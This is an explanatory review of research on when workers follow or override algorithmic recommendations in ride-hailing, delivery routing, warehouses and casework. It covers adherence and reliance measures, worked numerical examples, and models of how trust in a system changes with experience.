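# When workers follow or override algorithmic recommendations

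## Recommendations, trust and overrides at work

An algorithmic recommendation at work is a suggestion from software about which task a person should do, or where, when or in what order to do it. The person can decline it. Drivers receive suggestions about where to wait for passengers, couriers about the order of their stops, warehouse packers about which box to use, and managers about which staff to move where. Workers often do something else, and researchers in operations management, economics, psychology and computer science have studied whether they are right to do so, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

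After a ride-hailing driver drops off a passenger, the app may suggest moving to a zone ten minutes away, where the platform expects more requests than the cars nearby can serve. *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (Brar, Su and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study built on New York City taxi data, models what happens next in three steps. The driver accepts or rejects the suggestion, arrives in some zone, and gets a passenger or stays idle.

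A repositioning recommendation is a suggestion that the driver move, and the driver has real alternatives to it. For *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022) surveyed 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States and gave them four options: stay near the last drop-off, drive to a surge area (where a bonus applies because cars are scarce), drive to an area of high demand at normal fares, or cruise on experience and intuition.

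An assignment, unlike a recommendation, is work that the organisation expects the person to carry out, whether or not the person can refuse at some cost. The same app can issue both, so Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in a qualitative study of Uber and Lyft drivers, looked separately at algorithms that assign work and algorithms that offer information. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which analysts received lists of cases to work through (an assignment) and, for randomly chosen cases, a suggested completion date (a recommendation). The difference matters for interpreting the evidence because people carry out assignments for many reasons besides thinking them sensible.

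Adherence means doing what the system recommended; many papers call it compliance. To know what a recommendation changed, one also needs the worker's baseline policy, which is what the worker would do without it. For *i-Rebalance* (2024), 99 drivers for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi first ranked nine squares on a map by their own preference, and only then saw a recommendation to visit one of them. Brar and colleagues build the baseline into a formula. If a driver accepts a recommendation with probability μ, and after rejecting it would choose the recommended zone anyway with probability L, the chance that the driver ends up there is

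μ + (1 − μ) × L.

If μ is 0.6 and L is 0.2, the probability that the driver goes to the suggested zone is 0.68. Eight of those 68 percentage points come from occasions when the driver rejected the suggestion but went to the zone anyway. If the driver would have gone there 20% of the time without a suggestion, the recommendation added only 48 points, although a map of car positions would show the driver there 68% of the time.

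A driver who does anything other than what the app recommended has deviated, whatever the reason. They may have missed the notification, found the road closed, or stopped for lunch. An override is a deliberate deviation in which a person substitutes their own decision for the system's.

The best reason for an override is private information, which is information about the case that the worker has and the system lacks. Our driver may have noticed that a concert two streets away is about to end. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports a field experiment in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where packers deviated from the packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, in part because they had more information than the algorithm and found better solutions. Overall, though, the deviations lengthened packing time, so the fact that workers have private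 information does not show that the typical deviation is a good one. The system also holds information that the worker lacks. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021), which describes a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft, points out that drivers cannot observe what other drivers are doing, and so cannot easily avoid all heading for the same place.

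### Trust and adherence

Trust here means a person's belief that acting on the system's recommendations will turn out well. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it more generally as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour, because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. For example, a driver may believe a suggestion to move but stay put because they are tired, or doubt it but go because a bonus is on offer.

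*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers who used a tool that recommended working hours. It found that more finely broken-down estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when they had little trust in it. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which means letting a system make recommendations at all, from compliance, which means following them. Brar and colleagues use "confidence" for the platform's estimate of the probability that a driver will accept. This makes computation easier, but their model cannot represent a driver who trusts the app and declines, or who distrusts it and accepts.

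Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the system has achieved so far), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether that intent favours the user). A driver might judge the app by last week's results, by what they understand of how it forecasts demand, or by whose earnings they think it is meant to raise. A driver who sees good results may still doubt the app's purpose. Lee and See suggest that trust is more fragile when it rests on only one basis.

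More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust matches how good the recommendations are, both overall and case by case, and matching them case by case is harder. Suppose a driver who goes to the recommended zone finds a passenger quickly 90% of the time on Friday evenings and 50% of the time on Tuesday afternoons, and receives equally many suggestions in each period. A driver who always expects a 70% success rate is right on average but trusts the system too little on Fridays and too much on Tuesdays. Lee and See would say that this driver's trust has low temporal specificity, because it does not change with the circumstances that make the system better or worse. They apply the same idea to a system's different functions, since it may forecast demand well and travel times badly.

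### When following is the right thing to do

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the worker can follow or override it, which gives four cases. Here, a recommendation is right if following it could be expected to serve the goal at least as well as what the worker would have done without it, and wrong if the worker's own choice was better.

| | The worker follows | The worker overrides |
|---|---|---|
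| **Recommendation right** | Justified adherence: the driver leaves a quiet street for a busy zone | Under-reliance: the driver stays on the quiet street |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Over-reliance: the driver leaves just before the concert ends | Justified override: the driver waits for the concert crowd |

Relying on automation too much or too little is an old error. Lee and See call the first misuse and the second disuse. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also describe disuse by paper-mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits the controllers offered.

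The table compares recommendations with the baseline policy, whereas much of the research compares them with a known correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, reports a similar grid that uses a correct answer to classify advice as right or wrong. Experimenters can usually supply that answer. The table uses the baseline policy because the correct answer is seldom known at work, and because a mediocre suggestion is still worth following if the worker would have done worse without it.

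The outcome also doesn't show which of the four cases has occurred. Demand changes quickly. Ong and colleagues note that Uber updates its prices every two minutes, and that an opportunity may have vanished by the time a driver reaches it. For this reason, experienced drivers have advised against "chasing the surge". A driver can follow a sound recommendation and sit idle, or ignore it and be lucky, and either way doesn't see what the other choice would have brought.

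Full adherence is the right goal only if the system is never worse than the worker. If the system is better on average but worse in some cases, overriding it in those cases improves results, so not every override is a loss. In the Friday and Tuesday example, suppose the driver's own choice of zone leads to a quick passenger 60% of the time on both days. A driver who never follows the app succeeds 60% of the time, and one who always follows it succeeds 70% of the time. A driver who follows it on Fridays and overrides it on Tuesdays succeeds 75% of the time, while following only half of the recommendations.

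The argument assumes that workers can tell the two kinds of case apart. A worker who overrides a random half of the recommendations in both periods succeeds 65% of the time, and would do better to follow them all. The case for discretion therefore depends on whether workers override the system where it is weak, which has to be checked separately for each workplace.

Three terms recur in explanations of why workers follow or override algorithmic recommendations. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice where one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes softer forms, in which people prefer human judgement in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), is the opposite preference,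 in which people give more weight to advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory information, even when that information is correct.

Algorithm aversion tends to make workers rely too little on recommendations, while automation bias tends to make them rely too much. Both can occur in the same workplace, or in the same person on different days, and an average adherence rate would conceal them. For example, one driver may dismiss every suggestion after a single wasted trip, while a colleague follows the same app's suggestion to leave an area where a crowd is gathering.

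Low adherence is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since a driver who ignores the app might have ignored a human dispatcher too. Researchers sometimes use the term more broadly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study on a large Asian ride-hailing platform, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply it to drivers' reluctance to follow repositioning recommendations, which they explain partly by the drivers' own experience of a place and time.

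### The kinds of work behind the evidence

Much of the general research on advice from algorithms comes from settings unlike a job. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Evidence from actual work is scarcer and comes mainly from driving, delivery, warehouses, retail, staffing and office caseloads. The studies also use different methods. A field experiment changes something at random in a real workplace, while observational data record what people did without such a change. A laboratory game puts participants in an artificial task, and a simulation computes what would happen if people behaved as a model assumes. A special issue of the journal *Management Science* had 39 papers, including eight with field experiments, four with observational data, 15 with theory and 14 with incentivised experiments, according to its *Introduction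 to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

Findings do not carry over easily from one kind of work to another, and three differences account for much of the difficulty.

Jobs differ in how soon workers see the result of following or overriding a recommendation. A packer knows at once whether the items fit the box. A driver knows within minutes whether a passenger has turned up, but luck makes any single result a poor guide to whether the decision was right. A courier finds out at the door that a customer is away, but can judge the whole route only at the end. A manager who moves a cashier to another counter may see the queue there shorten without noticing problems at the counter the cashier left. Results take longer still in pricing and casework. A worker who changes a price has to pick out the effect from later sales, and an analyst may not learn whether a suggested completion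 date was realistic until the date is near.

Penalties for refusal differ just as much. The drivers Ashkrof and colleagues surveyed can wait or cruise as they like. Lyft drivers qualify for a bonus when they enter the recommended zone and receive it after completing their next ride, so those who stay away forgo money. Warehouse workers often have less freedom. At an Alibaba warehouse described in a UCLA Anderson Review research brief, pickers (the workers who collect ordered goods from the shelves) receive a list of about 20 items, then another when they finish. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), an ethnography of Amazon's fulfilment centres, describes workers who face managers' interventions and imposed productivity demands. Under such conditions, a deviation that takes extra time can be risky even where no rule forbids it. In retail pricing, a person's override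 may not take effect. In a field experiment that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran on 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked some of the price changes that people had proposed.

The remaining difference is whose interest the recommendation serves. Lyft's algorithm positions drivers to maximise short-run revenue from riders' fares, and the recommendations that Liu and colleagues studied aim at efficiency across the whole platform. Either goal may or may not suit the individual driver, who bears the cost of a wasted trip. The Alibaba pickers earn an hourly wage, so a badly planned route costs their employer more than it costs them. How a decision fits the four cases therefore depends on the goal used to judge it. A driver who declines a long empty drive may be under-reliant by the platform's measure but still have made the right choice for themselves.

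## Measuring whether workers follow recommendations, and when they should

To measure adherence, an organisation logs each recommendation, what the worker did and the outcome. It then estimates what the worker would have done without the recommendation, which lets it separate adherence to good recommendations from adherence to bad ones.

The log alone gives the simplest measure:

adherence rate = recommendations followed ÷ recommendations made.

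The adherence rate depends on which recommendations are counted and how long workers have to act on them. Suppose an app sends a driver 500 suggestions to move. The driver opens 400 of them and reaches the suggested zone within 15 minutes 280 times. The adherence rate is 56% of the suggestions sent or 70% of those opened, and a limit of 20 minutes could raise both figures. The log should therefore record when each recommendation appeared, whether the worker opened it, what other options the worker had, and any confidence score the system computed for it.

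The most direct way to find the baseline policy is to ask workers, before they see the recommendation, what they would do, as *i-Rebalance* did with Didi drivers. This is normal in the laboratory, where Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. At work, asking adds time to every decision.

A company can also hide recommendations at random. In one case out of ten, say, the system computes a recommendation and logs it but does not show it. Then

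effect on behaviour = share taking the recommended action when they see it − share taking it when they do not.

For the driver described earlier, this is 68% − 20%, or 48 percentage points. This method gives an average for a group of decisions and cannot identify which ones the recommendation changed.

Where neither method is possible, researchers assume what people do by default. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an evacuation on a Massachusetts highway network and assumed that travellers who decline a recommended route take the one that would be shortest in free-flowing traffic. Such an assumption is easy to make, but it misclassifies anyone whose habits differ.

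### Two workers with the same adherence rate

Suppose two workers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 800) | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 200) | 150 (75%) | 30 (15%) |
| Adherence rate | 75% | 75% |
| Good decisions (of 1,000) | 650 | 890 |

A good decision here means following a right recommendation or overriding a wrong one. Worker A follows three quarters of the right recommendations and three quarters of the wrong ones, so A does not distinguish between them. Following every recommendation would give A 800 good decisions. Worker B makes 890, but a dashboard of adherence rates would show the same rate for both workers.

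Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the loss from imperfect decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following too many or too few recommendations, and discrimination loss, which comes from following the wrong ones. They calculate both by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the same number of recommendations but chooses which to follow as well as possible.

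In the example, assume that every recommendation differs from what the worker would have done, and that the worker has enough information to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. An ideal decision-maker who followed 750 recommendations would override all 200 wrong ones and 50 right ones, making 950 good decisions out of 1,000. Both workers therefore have a reliance loss of 50 decisions. Worker A also has a discrimination loss of 300, and Worker B has one of 60. Telling both workers to follow the system more often would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of A's two losses.

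Nobody can always tell which choice is correct, so the ideal should be the best anyone could do with the available information. This is hard to estimate when every case is unique. Looking up the correct choice for each case in the data sets the standard too high, so Guo, Wu and colleagues also compute a more cautious estimate from groups of similar cases.

They applied the method to three earlier online experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even ideal use of human judgement would have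 added little. It is worth checking for this before paying to improve workers' overrides.

When researchers have recorded the person's initial decision, they often use a pair of measures that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* both describe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when a person and an AI system disagree and one of them is right, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) counts them case by case:

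relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

Under the assumptions above, Worker A scores 75% and 25%, and Worker B scores 90% and 85%. A worker who follows every recommendation scores 100% and 0%, so neither score is very informative without the other.

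These measures require knowing which recommendations were right. At work, an organisation might have experts review a sample of cases, or judge recommendations by their results where luck plays a small part. It could instead check whether workers follow recommendations more often when the system's confidence is higher. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) calls this behaviour-based measurement, as opposed to outcome-based measurement, which uses correct answers. Behaviour-based measurement depends on accurate confidence scores. If a system assigns high confidence to wrong recommendations for rainy Mondays, a worker who rightly overrides them will appear to have poor judgement.

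### Quantities and routes

Some recommendations are quantities, and a worker can follow them part of the way. For these, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

If a store manager plans to put 6 people on the checkouts, the system recommends 10, and the manager settles on 9, the weight on advice is (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it. The measure is undefined when the initial plan equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. An average of 0.5 can come from managers who always split the difference or from managers who adopt half of the recommendations and ignore the rest. Like the adherence rate, the weight on advice does not measure whether the recommendation was good.

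Delivery routes need other measures, because a crew can follow part of the planned order of stops and change the rest. *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), an MIT capstone project, compared planned and actual routes at a large soft-drink company. This observational study covers one year of deliveries from 18 distribution centres in Mexico and the United States. Crews received the plan at the start of the route and no instructions afterwards. Li and Phillips thought the company probably did not enforce the plan, so it was in effect a recommendation.

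Li and Phillips defined three measures besides a simple yes or no for whether the crew left the planned order:

sequence deviation = planned links not driven ÷ all planned links

distance deviation = actual distance ÷ planned distance − 1

straight-line deviation = straight-line length of the actual order ÷ straight-line length of the planned order − 1.

A link is the leg from one stop to the next. A plan that runs from the depot to stops 1, 2, 3 and 4 and back has five links. A crew that swaps stops 2 and 3 drops three of them, so the sequence deviation is 60%, even if the two stops are close together and the route is barely longer. Distance deviation measures the extra kilometres, but it also reflects which streets the driver took. Straight-line deviation ignores the streets and isolates the effect of the order.

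Crews left the planned order on 75.1% of the 55,525 routes. The two countries looked very different:

| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Routes that left the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Planned links not driven, on those routes | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| Extra straight-line distance, on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

American crews deviated far more often, but deviations in Mexico added far more distance. Across all routes, including those where crews followed the plan, deviations added an average of about 5.5% to the distance in Mexico and 1.4% in the United States. Someone looking only at adherence rates would think Mexico had the smaller problem.

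The 75% figure also depends on route length, because a single change is enough for a route to count as a deviation. A crew with a 10% chance of departing from the plan at each of 13 stops would deviate on about 75% of routes. The crews in this study made much larger changes than that, typically dropping more than half of the planned links when they deviated.

Li and Phillips then used features of the route, such as the number of stops and their postcodes, to predict deviations. Their models correctly classified 71% of routes in Mexico and 84% in the United States. The American model improved little on always predicting a deviation, which would have been right about 80% of the time. In Mexico, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 54% of the time, so the model added about 17 points. The models explained between 37% and 57% of the variation in extra straight-line distance.

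Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value, but the distance figures support only the conclusion that the deviations made routes longer. A crew that drives further to reach a shop before its morning rush looks inefficient on all three measures.

Newer records of planned and actual work vary in what researchers can learn from them. Konovalenko and Iversen (2024), in *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset*, published planned and actual stop orders from a logistics company in two countries, along with driver identifiers and delivery time windows. Researchers can use these data to check whether a driver left the plan to meet a time window and whether the same drivers deviate repeatedly. Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025), in *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, analysed more than 20,000 past routes of a Norwegian logistics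 company, and their models predicted deviations 19% more accurately than baseline methods.

Deviation is much rarer in some warehouses. Leroy (2025), in *Understanding variations in the order picking process*, examined more than two years of records on over 500 workers in one warehouse and found that pickers changed the prescribed order in almost 5% of picking tours.

Other route data don't include the planned route. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) notes that Amazon's drivers often deviate from planned routes. But *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) lists fields for Amazon's public dataset that include the order in which drivers visited stops and a quality rating, but no planned order. Researchers can compute an optimal route themselves, as Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last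 Mile Delivery*, did for couriers in Shanghai, but they then measure deviation from a route the courier may never have seen.

### Errors that distort the measures

A worker's action may match a recommendation only by coincidence, as when an app sends drivers to the airport and they always go there anyway. If so, adherence drops sharply when the recommendation departs from the worker's habit. To exclude such coincidences, Guo, Wu and colleagues count reliance only when the person and the system disagree. Guo, Shen and colleagues add that a planner learns nothing about compliance from recommendations that match travellers' habits, so a recommendation that goes against habit has some value as a test.

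Asking workers for their own choice first distinguishes those who follow a recommendation from those who would have made the same choice anyway, but it might alter their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in an experiment where online participants assessed the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's advice were about as accurate as those who saw the advice immediately. However, Guo, Wu and colleagues, who included this experiment among those they reanalysed, question how comparable the two groups were, and workers in a hurry may react differently. Hiding recommendations at random avoids the possible effect of asking first.

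Measurement is also difficult because the log shows the outcome only of the option the worker took. Suppose packers override mainly on awkward packages, which take them 12 minutes but would have taken 13 the system's way. Each override saves a minute, but overriding looks two minutes slower because the packages where packers follow the system take 10 minutes. A warning sign is that the overridden cases already differed from the others in size, difficulty or time of day before the worker decided. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences recorded in the log, but not for what the packer saw but the system did not record.

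Randomisation is the better remedy. Randomly hiding some recommendations shows what happens without them, and randomly blocking some overrides shows what would have happened if the worker had followed the recommendation. Because drivers compete for the same passengers, those who receive recommendations can affect the results of those who don't, so a platform should hide recommendations for whole areas or periods. In a few settings, an analyst can calculate at least part of the missing outcome. Li and Phillips could compute the straight-line length of a planned route that nobody drove, but could not tell whether its customers would have been in.

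Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, which reveals little about whether they rely on it at the right times. The gig drivers studied by Chen and colleagues relied on a tool they had little trust in. Trust and behavior are also mismatched when trust ratings rise while adherence stays the same, or when workers with equal ratings follow recommendations at very different rates.

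Workers' behaviour and their stated trust measure different things, so it makes sense to collect both and link them for each worker. The survey question should have an answer that an analyst can check. Unlike a trust score from 1 to 7, the answer to "How many of the next ten suggestions do you expect to turn out well?" can be compared with the actual success rate, separately for Friday evenings and Tuesday afternoons.

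Finally, workers sometimes give the system false information. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2025) uses observational data from a leading Indian delivery company, where some agents recorded "customer unavailable" without having gone to the address. It estimates that these false entries reduced the next day's successful deliveries by 1.60% and successful first-attempt deliveries by 1.86%. A driver can just as easily tap "accept" on a recommendation and then go elsewhere. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), which summarises a study in *Organization Science*, workers who dislike a new technology often pretend to comply instead of openly resisting.

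Signs of false reporting include a failed delivery that an agent enters from several kilometres away and a team with perfect adherence for months. Li and Phillips found depots and months with no recorded deviations and dropped them as probable recording errors. That was reasonable, but if some of those crews did follow the plan, the true deviation rate was below 75%. An independent record of the action, such as vehicle location or a package scan, would have shown whether they did. Workers also have less reason to fake adherence if their pay and discipline do not depend on it.

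## Models of how trust changes with experience

A trust survey measures trust at a single moment. To predict whether a driver who just wasted a trip on one suggestion will follow the next, researchers need a model of how trust changes between recommendations. The earliest quantitative models came from laboratory studies of plant operators. Most later models, including those for drivers, keep their central idea that trust depends on its previous level and on how the system just performed.

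### Plant operators and the first equations

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly after trials with a reliable pump and fell sharply after the two faults.

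Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. In simplified form, it is

trust now = φ × previous trust + A × performance − B × fault,

where φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of previous trust that carries over, and "fault" is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not. Suppose φ is 0.8 and a normal trial adds 1.6 points. Trust then settles at 8, because 0.8 × 8 + 1.6 = 8. A fault that costs 3 points takes it down to 5, and the next three normal trials bring it back to 5.6, 6.1 and 6.5. The operator has recovered only about half of the lost trust after three good trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation with four experiments on a simulated plant, likewise found that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

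*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that Lee and Moray told participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, and their faith and trust in it. These instructions may have made participants' reported trust follow performance more closely than it otherwise would have.

The psychologist Bonnie Muir argued that people override a machine when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in it. Lee tested trust and self-confidence together. A model that combined them with each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the standing preferences matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

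The comparison with self-confidence helps explain why trust ratings don't always predict adherence. Suppose a driver thinks their own choice of zone works 60% of the time. If a bad trip lowers their trust in the app from 0.65 to 0.55, they stop following it. If it lowers their trust from 0.95 to 0.75, they keep following it, even though their trust fell by twice as much.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two more laboratory experiments on a simulated process plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and controlled the rest manually, as the equations would predict. But with a few exceptions, their trust changed very little with experience. It fell after any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, and a model that uses only results would not predict a drop in that case.

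### Counting successes and failures

Many recent models are based on a running count of good and bad outcomes. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) set out to model three properties of trust found in earlier experiments: it depends on its value a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience.

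Their model has two totals, α for evidence in the system's favour and β for evidence against it. Trust is the favourable share:

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

After a success, α rises by ε₁. After a failure, β rises by ε₀. The starting values of α and β represent what the worker thought of the system before using it, and ε₁ and ε₀ represent how strongly the worker reacts to good and bad results. The model is named after the beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1. The values of α and β determine the curve's shape. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and it narrows as α and β grow.

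For example, a driver might start with α = β = 2 and count a failure twice as much as a success (ε₁ = 1, ε₀ = 2). Trust starts at 0.50. A success raises α to 3 and trust to 3/5, or 0.60. If the next suggestion fails, β rises to 4 and trust drops to 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than at the start. A failure followed by a success also gives 3/7, whereas in Lee and Moray's equation the order matters because the effect of a fault fades with each later trial.

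In the Beta model, trust becomes more stable with experience because each new outcome is added to a larger total. After 20 successes and 10 failures, the driver's success and failure totals are both 22, and trust is back at 0.50. Another failure would lower it only to 0.48, whereas a failure on the first suggestion would have lowered it to 0.33.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. Suppose a share p of the recommendations succeeds. After n recommendations whose results the worker has seen, about pn have succeeded and (1 − p)n have failed, so

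trust ≈ (α₀ + ε₁pn) ÷ (α₀ + ε₁pn + β₀ + ε₀(1 − p)n),

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting totals. As n grows, the starting totals become negligible and n cancels out:

long-run trust = ε₁p ÷ (ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p)).

If 70% of recommendations succeed and failures count double, this is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54.

| Recommendations that succeed | Long-run trust, equal weights | Failures count double | Failures count triple |
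|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Trust matches an algorithm's success rate only if successes and failures have equal weight. Otherwise, further experience does not close the gap between trust and the success rate. If failures count double, for example, an algorithm would have to succeed 82% of the time for trust to settle at 0.70.

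A gap of this size can change what the worker does. In the earlier example, the driver's own choice of zone works 60% of the time and the app's works 70% of the time. If the driver knows their own success rate accurately but counts the app's failures double, their trust settles at 0.54, below their self-confidence of 0.60, and they override the better app. If they also count their own failures double, their self-confidence settles at 0.43 and they follow the app. Under-reliance therefore comes from judging the app's failures more harshly than one's own, which is close to algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and not from harshness towards failures alone.

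A driver may also have good reason to weigh failures heavily if a wasted trip loses more than a successful one gains. But the resulting number then reflects the size of the losses as well as their likelihood, so it no longer estimates how often the suggestions work.

### How well the Beta model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from a laboratory experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They received advice on the threats from a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each participant completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one.

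To predict one person's trust ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical starting totals and sensitivities from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these estimates to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

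The model's error depended partly on how often it received a new rating, falling to 0.059 with one every second trial and rising to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simple rule that trust will equal the person's last rating. That rule could do well when trust settles quickly, so the test doesn't show how much counting successes and failures improves the predictions.

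The average error also hides people the model does not describe. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four participants reported almost no trust on nearly every trial, however well the detector did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted the Beta model to each participant separately, again found three types, and built a model to predict a person's type from their characteristics.

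Another test is how fast trust recovers. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) asked participants to rate their trust in an automated vehicle at each intersection. After trust fell, it recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The Beta model can reproduce this. With the sensitivities used above, a new driver whose trust has reached 0.60 after one success rises to 0.67 after a second. A driver who has had four successes and then a failure is also at 0.60, but rises only to 0.64 after the next success because their totals are larger. In Lee and Moray's equation, two people with the same trust always recover at the same speed.

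Large totals make trust slow to adjust when the system itself changes. Guo and Yang assume that its reliability stays constant. Suppose a driver has followed 1,000 suggestions from an app with a 70% success rate, and an update then raises the rate to 90%. After another 100 suggestions, modeled trust is only 0.56, although it would eventually reach 0.82. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026), a simulation study of traffic in which some route guidance is false, adds a forgetting factor that gradually discounts old evidence, so trust keeps responding to recent results. In that model a failure counts five times as much as a success. With the same weighting, the plain Beta model would hold trust at 0.32 for guidance that is right 70% of the time. The paper describes its trust parameters as illustrative, and they were not estimated from field data.

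The driver model of Brar and colleagues, who revised their preprint in July 2026, has the same limitation. They use the Beta formula for the platform's estimate of how likely a driver is to accept a suggestion, and prove that the estimate rises after a success, falls after a failure and converges after an unbroken run of either. These properties follow from the formula, so the proof is not evidence that drivers behave this way. Their simulation draws each driver's ε₁ and ε₀ at random between 0.1 and 1.9, so if 70% of suggestions succeed, the long-run estimate could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.98. Guo and Yang found that most of their participants weighed failures more than successes, but the simulated drivers have no such overall tendency.

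### When workers don't see what they turned down

Guo and Yang's participants could see how the detector performed on every trial, but a driver who rejects a suggestion does not learn how it would have worked out.

Brar and colleagues leave α and β unchanged whenever a driver rejects a suggestion, so distrustful drivers learn slowly. Out of 100 suggestions, a driver who accepts with probability 0.8 sees about 80 results, while one who accepts with probability 0.1 sees about 10. But since the probability of accepting never reaches zero, even a distrustful driver sometimes tries the app again, and the formula for long-run trust still holds.

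Learning can stop altogether if drivers follow the app only when they trust it more than themselves. Suppose a driver's own choices work 45% of the time, the app's work 70% of the time, and the driver starts with a trust of 0.50 and counts each failure twice as heavily as a success. If the first suggestion fails, trust drops to 0.33 and the driver stops following. If the first succeeds and the second fails, trust drops to 0.43 and the driver also stops. So 51% of such drivers would give up within two suggestions. If they had kept following, their trust would have tended towards 0.54, which is above the 0.45 needed to continue. But drivers who stop see no more of the app's results, so they can't find out that the early failures were bad luck.

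Other models assume that rejecting a suggestion does change trust. In *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), a theoretical model of route recommendations, trust is a weighted average of a driver's past acceptances and rejections, and recent ones can count more. The paper adopts this rule because people are known to deviate from Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief. Oddly, accepting a suggestion raises trust even if the suggestion turns out badly, though the size of the change depends on the driver's regret.

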